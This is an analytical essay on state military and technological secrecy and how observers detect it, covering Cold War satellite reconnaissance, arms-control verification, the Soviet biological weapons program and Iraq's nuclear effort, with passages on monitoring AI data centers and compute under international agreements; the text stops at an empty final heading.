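# Information openness and what states can still hide: military and technological secrecy from the Cold War to AI

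## What states try to hide and what gives it away

States use military and technological secrecy to keep rivals from learning which weapons and new technologies they have, are building or intend to use. When secrecy works, it produces opacity, meaning that rivals have to plan on guesses. Spies, interception and reconnaissance satellites have long helped uncover what states hide. Open-source intelligence, the analysis of material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as commercial satellite images, social media posts and public records, increasingly does the same. The growth of this public material raises the question of whether states have become less able to hide what they build.

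In 1999, as private companies began to sell satellite images sharp enough to distinguish a truck from a tank, *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that hiding information was getting harder. In early 2022, when more than 100,000 Russian troops were massed near Ukraine and plainly visible in commercial images, a former defense imagery analyst writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, judged that "the veil of high-level secrecy is likely gone for good". The analyst acknowledged that satellite operators still need to know where to look, but expected billions of phones to supply the hints. An army on the move is an easy case, though, because it travels on roads and railways past people with cameras, few of whom will mistake a column of tanks for anything else. How far the claim applies to other secrets depends on what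 a rival wants to know and what traces the secret leaves.

### Existence, size, quality and purpose

A rival may want to know whether a program exists, how large it is, how good its products are, or what they are for. Learning one of these may not reveal the others.

A missile silo is large, fixed and useful only for launching a missile, so anyone with good images of the right area can find the silos there and count them. The images do not show the missiles' range, accuracy or payload, and if a silo's door is closed, they do not even show whether there is a missile inside.

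A biological laboratory is close to the opposite case. It can be small, and vaccine plants and university institutes use the same kinds of vessels to grow microbes and the same kinds of filters to protect their staff. The laboratory may even be publicly listed. Floor space is a poor guide to the size of a weapons program because a small stock of microbes can quickly multiply into a large one. The difference between a weapons laboratory and a civilian one lies almost entirely in what the people inside plan to do. Distinguishability is the ease with which an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and in biology it is low.

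An AI model is a file that developers produce in a large building by training it. They feed it huge quantities of text, images or other data, and a program adjusts it until it handles the patterns in them well. This whole process is called a training run. It takes place on AI chips, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at the same time. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from the US congressional commission that studies China, describes training as often the most compute-intensive part of building a model. Compute means the processing capacity of such chips, or the total calculation they perform. Because chips differ in power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would offer the same capacity. A training run produces the model weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each input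 influences the output. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file, and can run the model if they also have enough chips.

The data center that trains an AI model is much harder to hide than the file that holds the finished model. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) estimated that completing a training run of 10²⁷ calculations within two years would take about 20,000 H100 chips on at least 5,000 square meters of floor. The chips would draw 32 megawatts around the clock, as much as 26,000 US homes. A finished model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would occupy two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An outsider therefore has a fair chance of finding the building and estimating its size, but very little chance of judging how capable the model is. The exception is an open model, whose published weights anyone with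 the hardware can test. A model's purpose is as hard to determine as that of biological research, because the same weights can help a customer write a letter and help a general staff write an attack plan.

### Detecting, identifying, interpreting

Observers recognize a hidden activity by its signature, a physical or documentary trace such as heat, the shape of a building or a purchase record. The US National Photographic Interpretation Center, whose analysts read the film from reconnaissance flights and satellites, used the word more strictly. Its glossary (NPIC, 1967) reserved "signature" for a unique combination of features and called a single telling feature an "indicator", which could suggest what a site was for but not prove it.

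A silo under construction has a rich signature. NPIC listed the stages in order: clearing, grading, and excavation or boring of the shaft; building the silo up to surface level and backfilling around it; installing the doors and final grading; and paving the roads. An analyst who misses one stage may catch the next. Some of the best traces of AI chips are in documents. *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to police AI agreements, estimates that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. A laboratory's signature is weak by comparison, because its orders for growth media and filters look like those of similar civilian laboratories.

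An observer learns from a trace in three steps. Detection means noticing that something is there. Identification means naming it correctly, for example as a silo, a vaccine plant, or a data center. Interpretation means working out what its presence implies, such as that a country is enlarging its nuclear force. The steps differ in the evidence they require. US imagery analysts grade pictures from 0 to 9 by the tasks an analyst could perform with them. The IRARS Committee's *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* puts detecting a large building such as a factory at level 2, and telling a sedan from a station wagon at level 6. It also puts the road and fence pattern around a silo at level 2, but only if the silo is in an area where the analyst already knows there are missiles. Identifications also vary in certainty. NPIC called a function "possible" if it was more likely than the alternatives, "probable"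 if the alternatives looked quite doubtful, and "firm" only when the evidence permitted a definite identification.

Any one step can fail even when the others succeed. In 2013 an analyst writing in Janes, a defense publication, correctly identified a missile base in Saudi Arabia. Other researchers knew of the finding but gave it low priority, and they checked the site only every few years, when sharp images of it appeared for free on Google Earth. Nobody was comparing the much coarser images from the Landsat satellites, which recorded dramatic changes there within a few months of the identification, according to Trajectory's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications*.

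People can misinterpret satellite images even when the object is in full view. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, news organizations working from satellite images misreported the number of reactors on fire at Chernobyl in 1986 and the location of India's nuclear test sites in 1998. Analysts could make similar mistakes with AI data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellite images are useful for spotting construction but unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones. Analysts may even confuse a data center with another industrial building, unless they can identify it by its cooling equipment.

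Most observers find a laboratory's work hard to interpret. An analyst can know an institute's address, its director and its published papers, and still not know what the staff do on a closed floor. New missile silos can also be ambiguous, because each may hold a missile, or a few may hold missiles while the rest stand empty to draw an attacker's warheads. *Verification*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), observed that people generally agree fairly easily on the content of the evidence and much less easily on its meaning.

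### Watching with and without permission

States do much of this observation with their own satellites, sensors and interception, known as national technical means, which don't require the cooperation of the state being watched. The United States and Russia would operate them even without treaties because they supply basic intelligence, as the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* points out. The phrase entered arms control with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between Washington and Moscow. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* found it surprising that neither this treaty nor the later ones that relied on the phrase defined it. The US side avoided a definition because it did not want to discuss its more sensitive systems with the Soviets, and because an incomplete list might have left unlisted systems without protection. That protection was each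 party's promise not to interfere with the other's national technical means or impede them by deliberate concealment, so camouflage over a silo could itself be a violation.

Commercial satellites don't need a country's permission to photograph it either. The 1986 United Nations principles on civilian imaging from space give a country no right to approve pictures of its territory beforehand, but they do entitle it to buy copies at a reasonable price.

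On-site inspections by foreign or international inspectors require the consent of the state that receives them, normally through a treaty. Inspectors can look behind the silo door, take a sample from a fermentation vessel or compare a list of chips with the racks in a data centre. They may also see things that a rival could use in an attack, which is one reason why states refuse inspections. Diplomats customarily call satellites and interception "non-intrusive" by contrast. SIPRI thought the label strange because, by that standard, strangers could photograph a house from the air, listen to its telephone and question departing guests without intruding on the householder, as long as they stayed outside.

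Monitoring collects evidence about an activity, and verification is the judgment, based on that evidence, of whether a state is keeping a commitment. The Congressional Research Service describes this judgment as essentially political, because the evidence can be inconclusive. In an example from SIPRI, a treaty forbids a state to raise a missile's throw-weight, roughly the load it can carry, by more than 5 percent, but the available instruments can establish a change of that size with only about 50 percent confidence. Further study of the same data will not settle whether the state has cheated, so officials have to decide how much a possible breach matters. The traditional US standard requires only confidence in detecting militarily significant violations early enough to respond. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from VCDNP, a disarmament center in Vienna, accordingly treats diplomatic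 expertise as no less necessary than technical expertise.

Monitoring AI involves two tasks, as monitoring missiles does. Parshall distinguishes completeness, meaning that monitors have accounted for every chip that could train a model, from correctness, meaning that the owners use those chips as declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws much the same distinction for activity involving thousands of chips over several months. It gives satellite images and open sources only a supporting role, behind methods such as security features in the chips, devices attached to them and whistleblowers. An undeclared data center, one that a state has not disclosed to monitors, is a failure of completeness, while a declared one secretly used to train a forbidden model is a failure of correctness, which even a perfect map of the country's data centers would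 not reveal.

### Misses, false alarms and empty searches

A missed detection occurs when searchers fail to find a violation. A false alarm occurs when something innocent sets off the same response as a violation would. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. In SIPRI's example, a listening post that picks out only messages with certain key words spares its analysts a great deal of chatter but misses whatever the other messages contained.

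Reducing false alarms can mean missing more hidden facilities, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a country has 1,000 large industrial buildings, one of which hides an AI data center. A test that flags 90 percent of hidden data centers and 5 percent of ordinary buildings will flag about 50 ordinary ones, so a flagged building has less than a 2 percent chance of hiding the data center. If a stricter test flags only 0.5 percent of ordinary buildings but catches a hidden data center half the time, inspectors will visit about five ordinary buildings and have an even chance of missing the data center.

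A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds something. NPIC's analysts would "negate" a suspected target either when they found that it did not exist or when they could not identify it as what they had suspected, which are quite different findings. The center did record a negation date, that of the latest photograph showing no evidence of the target, which at least limited the claim to what a camera had captured by that day.

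How much an empty search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the hidden thing exists, and *d* the probability that the search would find it if it did. Leaving false alarms aside, the probability that it exists after a search has found nothing is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If the initial probability that a state is hiding something, *p*, is 30 percent, and a search with a 90 percent chance of detecting it, *d*, finds nothing, the probability falls to about 4 percent. If *d* is only 20 percent, it falls to about 26 percent. Repeated searches help if they are independent. Ten independent searches with a *d* of 20 percent would all miss a real target only about one time in nine. But ten satellite passes over the same roof are not independent, because whatever the roof hid from the first pass it also hides from the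 others.

For a silo, *d* is high wherever satellites cover the ground regularly, because the digging takes time and happens in the open. Parshall regards large AI data centers above about 10 megawatts as readily detectable by satellite, which would include the 20,000-chip site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal, but holds that nobody can rule one out with full confidence if its owner is actively hiding it. Both can be right if the difficulty is in identifying the site, since a satellite will record a building that size but an analyst may still mistake it for a warehouse. For a laboratory behind an ordinary facade, or a copied file of weights, *d* for a satellite is close to zero. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons program partly behind civilian institutes, and photographs showing nothing suspicious at those institutes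 were almost worthless as evidence that no such program existed.

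## The Cold War: estimates, satellites and what they missed

In the early 1950s Western governments knew very little about Soviet weapons. The police watched everyone, the West had few agents inside the country, and foreigners could see plenty of soldiers but almost nothing of the bases, deployed weapons or weapons factories. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, which introduces a collection of declassified estimates, the best views came at events the Soviet authorities controlled, such as the May Day parade. American analysts filled the gaps with assumptions about what Soviet leaders would want, and for several years they got the numbers badly wrong.

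### Radioactive dust, 1949

One secret became known because wind carried radioactive debris abroad. On September 3, 1949, an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters designed to catch debris from an atomic explosion, and technicians found radioactivity on them. All 111 of the detection network's earlier alerts had natural causes, so a CIA memorandum written six days later listed an explosion in Asia alongside innocent explanations, including a volcano and gases drifting from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington.

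More samples confirmed that a nuclear bomb had exploded. British planes caught traces of the same air mass north of Scotland, and the US Navy found debris in rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington, DC. Chemists looked for fission products, the fragments left when uranium or plutonium atoms split, which no volcano emits. Short-lived fission products disappear faster than long-lived ones, at known rates, so the mix shows how old they are. Scientists at Los Alamos put their age at a month or less. Others worked out that the bomb had used plutonium, and meteorologists traced the air back to an explosion between August 27 and 29. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb on August 29, in Kazakhstan. Stalin had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid spurring on the American program, and did not know that Washington could detect one. Burr (2009), who assembled the declassified record for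 the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, thinks President Truman's announcement on September 23 probably stunned Stalin.

It also stunned American forecasters. Their "most probable" date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, and CIA analysts repeated it in a paper three days before Truman spoke. Burr points out that the agency's own agents had learned that distilled calcium, which is used to make uranium metal, was being produced in East Germany, but that the office writing the estimates had not considered this. The filters could reveal a test after it happened, but only evidence like the calcium production could have warned that one was being prepared.

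### Open Skies and the bomber gap

At a summit in Geneva on July 21, 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military blueprints and let each other's planes photograph their territory without limit. The plan became known as Open Skies. A later study, *Open Skies*, describes it as partly a test of whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. Over the buffet that evening, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told Eisenhower that the flights would merely confirm the fragmentary information that both intelligence services already had. The Soviet reaction was "100 percent negative", according to the American record of the conversation.

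At an air display in 1955, Soviet commanders seem to have flown the same ten heavy bombers, which Western analysts called Bisons, around the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20. Since some of any air force's planes are always out of service, 20 in the air implied up to 40 in all. The ten were probably the only Bisons that then existed. In July the Soviets also showed three Bears, another type of heavy bomber that appeared to be in production.

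In March 1956 the US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bison and 35 Bear bombers, and predicted that it would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. An estimate two years earlier had projected only about 100 jet heavy bombers by that date. *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956) explains the new forecast by arguing that Soviet leaders would feel obliged to threaten America's nuclear forces and would have to rely mainly on aircraft until long-range missiles were ready, so they would build a great many bombers. The agencies admitted that they lacked the intelligence to estimate the planned size of the force "with a confidence that satisfies us". Their numbers were still used in the argument over the US defense budget as evidence of a "bomber gap" in Moscow's favor.

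That summer the CIA began flying over the Soviet Union without permission. Its U-2 spy plane cruised above 69,000 feet, where Soviet fighter pilots caught only glimpses of it. Between June 20 and July 10, 1956, U-2 pilots made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union, and in July they photographed nine long-range bomber bases. The US Air Force had claimed there were almost 100 Bison bombers, but the photographs showed none at any of the nine bases. Based on this evidence, the White House turned down Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers.

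The CIA's official history of the U-2 (1992) says these pictures ended the controversy. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, which is probably more accurate, says estimates of Soviet bomber production stayed too high until the end of 1957 and came close to the real figures only in 1958, after analysts had improved their methods and gained other sources. The absence of Bisons at nine bases was good evidence against a large force already in service, but it could not show how many bombers the factories would build over the next three years. The Soviet Union eventually built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service.

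Secrecy about the flights did little to deceive Moscow. Soviet radar operators tracked the planes, and Soviet diplomats protested with details of the routes. The secrecy mostly kept information from Americans. When the CIA gave Congress lower bomber figures in November 1956, it could not reveal their source, and some members suspected that the White House had ordered the reduction to hold down military spending. Many of the CIA's own analysts were not allowed to see the photographs either.

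### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks Soviet rockets had put the first two artificial satellites into orbit. In February 1959 Khrushchev declared that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs. That June, CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history by Parkinson and Potter.

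The best evidence came from test flights, which American intelligence could follow from outside the country. There were fewer of them than expected. In November 1958, after ten tests, a panel of outside experts had predicted another 20 to 30 by the following July, but by August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviets were working at a deliberate pace and not in a crash program. Since they were still testing the missile, the SS-6, everyone also assumed that they meant to deploy it widely. With no launch sites to count, analysts based their forecast on what one or two factories could produce. Parkinson and Potter compare that forecast, which the agencies approved in February 1960, with the number of launchers that later analysis showed the Soviets had deployed:

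| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies then disagreed about how to interpret the failure to find missiles. In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites, many of them from a list that the Air Force had been reluctant to share. It could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and rated four as possible and none as probable. The Air Force concluded that the search was missing sites, which was reasonable because U-2 pilots had never photographed large parts of the country. But CIA analysts had asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles, and calculated that a force of 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers as well as numerous factories.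 The unphotographed areas might contain a few launch pads, but it was much harder to explain why no source showed any trace of such a large workforce.

The CIA sent another U-2 to look, but on May 1, 1960 the Soviets shot it down on its way to suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Flights over the Soviet Union stopped. The agencies' estimate that August contained 36 dissenting footnotes and three rival forecasts of Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963, of 200, 400 and 700 missiles. Even the lowest, from the Army and Navy, was more than twice the actual number.

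That same month a satellite photographed Soviet territory, which the U-2 could no longer fly over. Corona was a joint project of the CIA and the Air Force to photograph the ground from orbit and drop the film back to earth in a capsule, which a plane would catch in mid-air. The National Reconnaissance Office's *CORONA* records that twelve missions failed and a thirteenth worked but carried no film. The next, launched on August 18, 1960, brought back pictures of 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory. According to the CIA, that was more than all the earlier U-2 flights had covered. The resolution was much lower than the U-2's, so Corona was better at searching a country than at examining a weapon, but the missile dispute required searching.

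A mission in December produced the first satellite photographs of an ICBM site, and pictures from June and July 1961 enabled analysts to identify two complexes. The analysts knew what to look for because the sites closely resembled installations at the test range. Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, also told his British and American handlers in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev was trying to create the impression of a force he did not have.

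In June 1961 the agencies' joint estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. By early September, individual agencies' figures ran from "a few" to 125, and an official summary for policymakers called the joint figure "probably too high". On September 21 *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, a new estimate since published by the State Department, cut the figure to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. The actual number that summer was four, so even the low end of the new estimate was two and a half times the actual number. Its forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for 1963 was correct, as the Soviets deployed 91.

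The photographs behind the September estimate gave good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Two of the five confirmed or possible complexes, at Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma, were in places that nobody had suspected. So the photographs settled the argument only in combination with the test record, Penkovskiy's reports and a better explanation of Soviet behavior. The SS-6 was enormous and burned super-cold fuel that crews could not leave in the missile for long, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few while engineers developed a replacement. Analysts had missed that decision, which photographs could not have shown. They had also been wrong about where the real threat lay. The same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Western Europe.

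### Three inspections or seven

Neither Corona satellites nor air filters could reliably detect nuclear explosions deep underground, which became the main obstacle when the two governments negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven.

The inspections were for seismic events that experts could not classify from afar. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction, so the first movement recorded at every seismic station should be a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push and others a pull. Earthquakes also tend to produce stronger surface waves than explosions with an equally strong initial shock. These differences were fairly clear for large events, but background noise could hide the first movement and the surface waves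 of a small event thousands of kilometers away. An event that started far below any possible test shaft had to be an earthquake, but many earthquakes are shallow, and their depth was hard to measure.

A state might also muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the material around it and sends out strong waves. In a big enough hole, the pressure on the walls is lower, and they flex instead of breaking. American scientists confirmed this effect, known as cavity decoupling, in a 1966 experiment in a Mississippi salt cavity, where it weakened the signal by a factor of about 70. But a state that wanted to cheat would have to dig the cavity, get rid of the spoil and contain the radioactive gas without anyone noticing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how opponents of a ban emphasized the most favorable conditions for cheating while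 supporters focused on the difficulties, and how neither side's standard of proof followed from the science alone.

Suppose that 30 Soviet events a year remained unexplained, and that inspectors chose among them at random and always recognized a test when they reached one. Three inspections would have a 10 percent chance of catching a single hidden test, and seven would have a 23 percent chance. If the Soviets hid five tests among the 30, the chances of catching at least one would rise to 43 and 76 percent. Whether three inspections would be enough depends on how many secret tests it takes to matter and how much a government fears exposure. Daley treats both numbers of inspections as political judgments about how much uncertainty is tolerable.

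Soviet negotiators had long regarded compulsory inspections as a cover for espionage. According to a 1963 American government paper cited in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), their chief worry was military, since inspectors traveling around the country might find targets for an attack. The two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could watch for violations from outside the other's territory, but it did not ban underground tests.

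### Counting silos from orbit

The next major agreements also mainly limited what each side could see for itself. In 1964 Washington had proposed a freeze on missiles, bombers and missile defenses, with extensive inspections. Moscow refused. American officials also had private doubts about inspections, because inspectors checking for new types of warhead might learn sensitive details of the American ones. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the US dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides stopped trying to limit the missiles themselves. Their interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers (silos and the launch tubes on submarines). Silos are easy to find and count, and a submarine has to be assembled in a shipyard and return to port, but a spare missile can be stored out of sight in a shed.

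Coe and Vaynman credit the agreement to the improvement in satellites between 1964 and 1972. Their argument is persuasive about what the negotiators chose to count, but less so about the timing. Corona had been photographing Soviet missile sites since 1960, and a US estimate in the State Department's published records already put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1964 within a narrow range, 205 to 235. A freeze at that level would have left the Soviet Union at a large disadvantage. By October 1972 the US count of Soviet launchers had risen to 1,527, according to a declassified estimate reposted by The Black Vault, a document archive. Satellites made it possible to verify a limit, but both sides also had to want one, and by 1972 the Soviets had caught up in numbers and could stop building without being at a disadvantage.

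The interim agreement repeated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty's ban on obstructing national technical means, which gave the parties a specific rule to cite in complaints. In 1973 Soviet officials objected to shelters that American crews had put over Minuteman silos during modernization work. The Americans replied that the shelters protected the concrete from bad weather, but later made the shelters smaller.

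The 1972 agreement limited launchers but not warheads. Both countries went on to fit several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals grew while the number of silos stayed the same. Under the next agreement, SALT II, if either side had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. This rule allowed hidden warheads to be accounted for by assuming the worst, but it still depended on being able to observe the tests and on knowing how many launchers there were.

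### Inspectors at the factory gate

Mobile missiles undermined that second condition. The Soviet SS-20, which could hit targets throughout Western Europe, rode on a vehicle that its crew could drive at night and hide in a shed or forest. When the two governments discussed abolishing land-based intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, neither could rely on satellites alone to confirm that the other had destroyed all of its missiles and was making no more.

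The United States at first proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviets refused because they expected inspectors to discover the strengths and weaknesses of their weapons. As a deal came closer, American officials began to consider that the same rule would let Soviet inspectors into American plants that held stealth technology and advanced radar. Some called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have entitled the Soviets to inspect a breakfast-cereal factory. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

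The hardest case was a Soviet factory that had made the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and would go on making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages and left the factory in closed canisters. Opening every canister would have revealed too much about the SS-25. American technicians developed an X-ray device for the factory gate that could measure the second stage, where the missiles differed, and reveal little else. In 1983 they had begun studying how to monitor factory gates, and they built a full-scale demonstration site.

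Politics in Moscow also changed. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected to inspections of Soviet forces in Europe because foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the weakness and disorganization of the divisions there. The political leaders overruled him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that these leaders had come to see military secrecy as protecting incompetence more than strength. In April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, was offering more intrusive inspections than Washington wanted, though some of his government's offers were probably bluffs.

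Under the resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, each side's inspectors checked the other's declared stocks, watched crews destroy the missiles, confirmed that bases had closed, made return visits at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside one factory in the other country. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Negotiators understood that the Soviets could still hide some violations. The Soviets remained sensitive about what they revealed, and later complained that the X-ray images were several centimeters larger than the rules allowed.

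The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, gave inspectors closer access to weapons because it limited the warheads on long-range missiles, and satellites could not see inside the nose cones. A visiting team could pick a missile at a base and have its hosts remove the nose section. The hosts could cover the warheads so that the visitors could count them without learning their design. The treaty also helped satellites see more by requiring a state, on request, to bring mobile launchers into the open at a chosen base so that the other side could photograph them from space. Both sides also had to leave most of the radio data from their missile tests unencrypted.

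### A radar and a germ program

In mid-1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a large radar deep inland might help guide a nationwide missile defense. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia.

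Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Analysts could compare it with other Soviet radars, and it closely resembled those built for early warning. Satellite photographs plainly showed its location and the direction it faced, the two features that made it a violation. Even in this favorable case, the photographs gave grounds for the accusation but did not settle the dispute over the radar's purpose, which lasted six years. The Soviets let a group of American congressmen walk around the unfinished building in 1987, but the dispute ended only in October 1989, when the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

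The Soviet biological weapons program was harder to see. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, but it allows work on dangerous microbes for protective purposes, such as making vaccines, and has no inspection system. American intelligence had known of Soviet research for years. The 1956 estimate that overpredicted the number of bombers also reported evidence of work on anthrax, plague, tularemia and brucellosis. It added that most biological agents do not keep well in large quantities, so an army would have to rely mainly on fresh production in wartime. That left few large depots to photograph, and the production plants could pass for civilian ones.

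After signing the convention, the Soviet government enlarged the program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization whose institutes did real pharmaceutical research and also developed weapons.

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak began in the industrial city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Émigrés brought out reports of an accident at a military laboratory, and in March 1980 the US government publicly raised the possibility that the Soviets were violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Livestock in the region did catch anthrax, and people can get it by eating infected animals, so some American scientists found the explanation plausible.

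Satellite photographs could show a closed military compound in the city, but not whether its staff were making a vaccine or a weapon, or whether the victims had eaten the bacteria or breathed them in. Medical evidence in Sverdlovsk answered the last question. Local pathologists had kept autopsy tissue samples that pointed to inhaled anthrax. In 1992 and 1993 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been in early April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the compound, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line.

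By then Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had exposed the wider program. After defecting to Britain in October 1989, he could explain that institutes with civilian names belonged to a single weapons effort, how they divided the work, and that it included plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Outsiders had been unable to infer this from the buildings. The program was far larger than Western governments had believed. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four of its sites and saw equipment that they thought excessive for civilian research, but their hosts still denied making weapons. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992 that the program had continued in breach of the convention.

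The discovery did not lead to a system of inspections. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the program by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. It found that the US government passed up the chance to secure routine inspections of Russian biodefense sites in the 1990s, primarily to protect its own sites.

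## Why being watched is costly: Iraq and the transparency–security trade-off

A government may keep inspectors out because it is hiding a forbidden weapon, or because they would see something else that an enemy could use. Iraq had both reasons at different times. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it concealed a huge effort to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. By 2003 it had no active weapons program, but years of obstructing inspections had helped convince the United States that it had one.

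### What Iraq hid before 1991

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires them to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Thome (1992), a former member of the agency's Iraq team, recalls that the agency knew little about the country beyond what it had learned on twice-yearly visits. Its inspectors checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists were working on several ways to enrich uranium. The agency could have requested a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere, and no government had asked for one in Iraq.

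*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, a 1992 account by Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who uncovered the program, reports that it employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, which sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of uranium-235, the lighter kind that fuels a bomb, more sharply than that of uranium-238. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then dropped it as inefficient, so hardly anyone expected a country to revive it. Iraqi engineers started from unclassified American data and added modern electronics. No export controls covered the parts. The engineers ordered the enormous iron cores for the magnets from Europe in a rough form, to avoid suspicion, and finished them in Iraq.

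The main plant stood in the open at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Its largest building measured about 80 by 120 meters, and two smaller ones beside it held 132 transformers of one megawatt each. The electricity arrived underground, and the site had no air defenses or rows of fences to mark it as important. During the war, analysts thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. Then an American pilot on a diverted mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance showed hundreds of people hauling equipment out of it. This reaction revealed the plant's importance, and bombers destroyed both it and an identical site in the north, although the analysts still did not know what the plant had been for.

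The inspectors learned that after the war. UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. According to the Arms Control Association, it also put the burden of proof on Iraq. The IAEA handled nuclear matters, and the new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest. Both now received intelligence from UN members. The first team to visit Tarmiya ruled out centrifuges and missiles, and the site's electricity supply suggested electromagnetic separation. At about the same time, an Iraqi defector claimed to have worked as an engineer on such a project.

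On June 23, 1991, guards refused to let inspectors into a military base where they could see boxed equipment through the fence. When the guards opened the gate three days later, the base was empty. On June 28 the team arrived at another compound without warning. The guards again kept them out but allowed some of them to climb a water tower, where they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove 30 kilometers around the compound and photographed the convoy, which was carrying parts of the separators, while Iraqi security men fired at them. In September a team in Baghdad found design calculations for a bomb. The next day it seized the program's procurement and personnel records, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days.

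Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. That seems too short for Tarmiya. The plan was for 70 separators, which could have made enough highly enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year, but only eight were running when the plant was bombed. Workers had been installing about one a month, so the other 62 would have taken about five years. An assessment published by the Federation of American Scientists also describes the plant as years from completion. But Iraq had a quicker option. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash program to make a weapon from the highly enriched uranium that the IAEA was already monitoring, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. The inspectors did not know about this plan.

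### Why Iraq obstructed inspectors after it had disarmed

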